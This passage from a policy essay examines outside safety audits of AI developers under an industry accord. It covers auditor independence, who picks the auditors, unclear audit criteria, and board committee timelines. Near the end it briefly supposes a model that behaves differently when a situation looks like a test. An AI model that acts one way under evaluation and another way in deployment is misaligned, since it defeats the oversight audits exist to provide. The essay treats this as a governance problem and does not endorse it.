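How much this helps depends on what the company asks the auditor to do. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic committed to outside reviews about once a year, but these covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could have confirmed that the company followed its process for Mythos 5.2 without saying whether the risk was low. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve developers had promised to let outside evaluators write their findings without interference. A board committee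 should therefore receive the auditor's report directly, before managers can edit it.

The committee should probably choose the safety auditor as well. After Enron, Congress required the audit committees of American listed companies to appoint and oversee their financial auditors, because an auditor is less likely to criticise managers who can end its contract. The companies have agreed on dates, but these leave open who will choose the safety auditors.

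It is also unclear what criteria the auditors will use. The companies must hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Financial auditors, by contrast, can check a company's accounts against detailed rules that thousands of companies follow. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work for firms that sell such assessments and would benefit from rules that favour established firms. But they are right that a company choosing among unregulated auditors can pick a lenient one.

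Even if a strict auditor reports that a model behaves differently when a situation looks like a test, the directors have to understand the report and decide whether the company should release the model anyway. The accord's board committee is supposed to turn such findings into decisions. But the companies have agreed to hire an auditor by the end of December, and only to aim for a committee meeting by the end of January.
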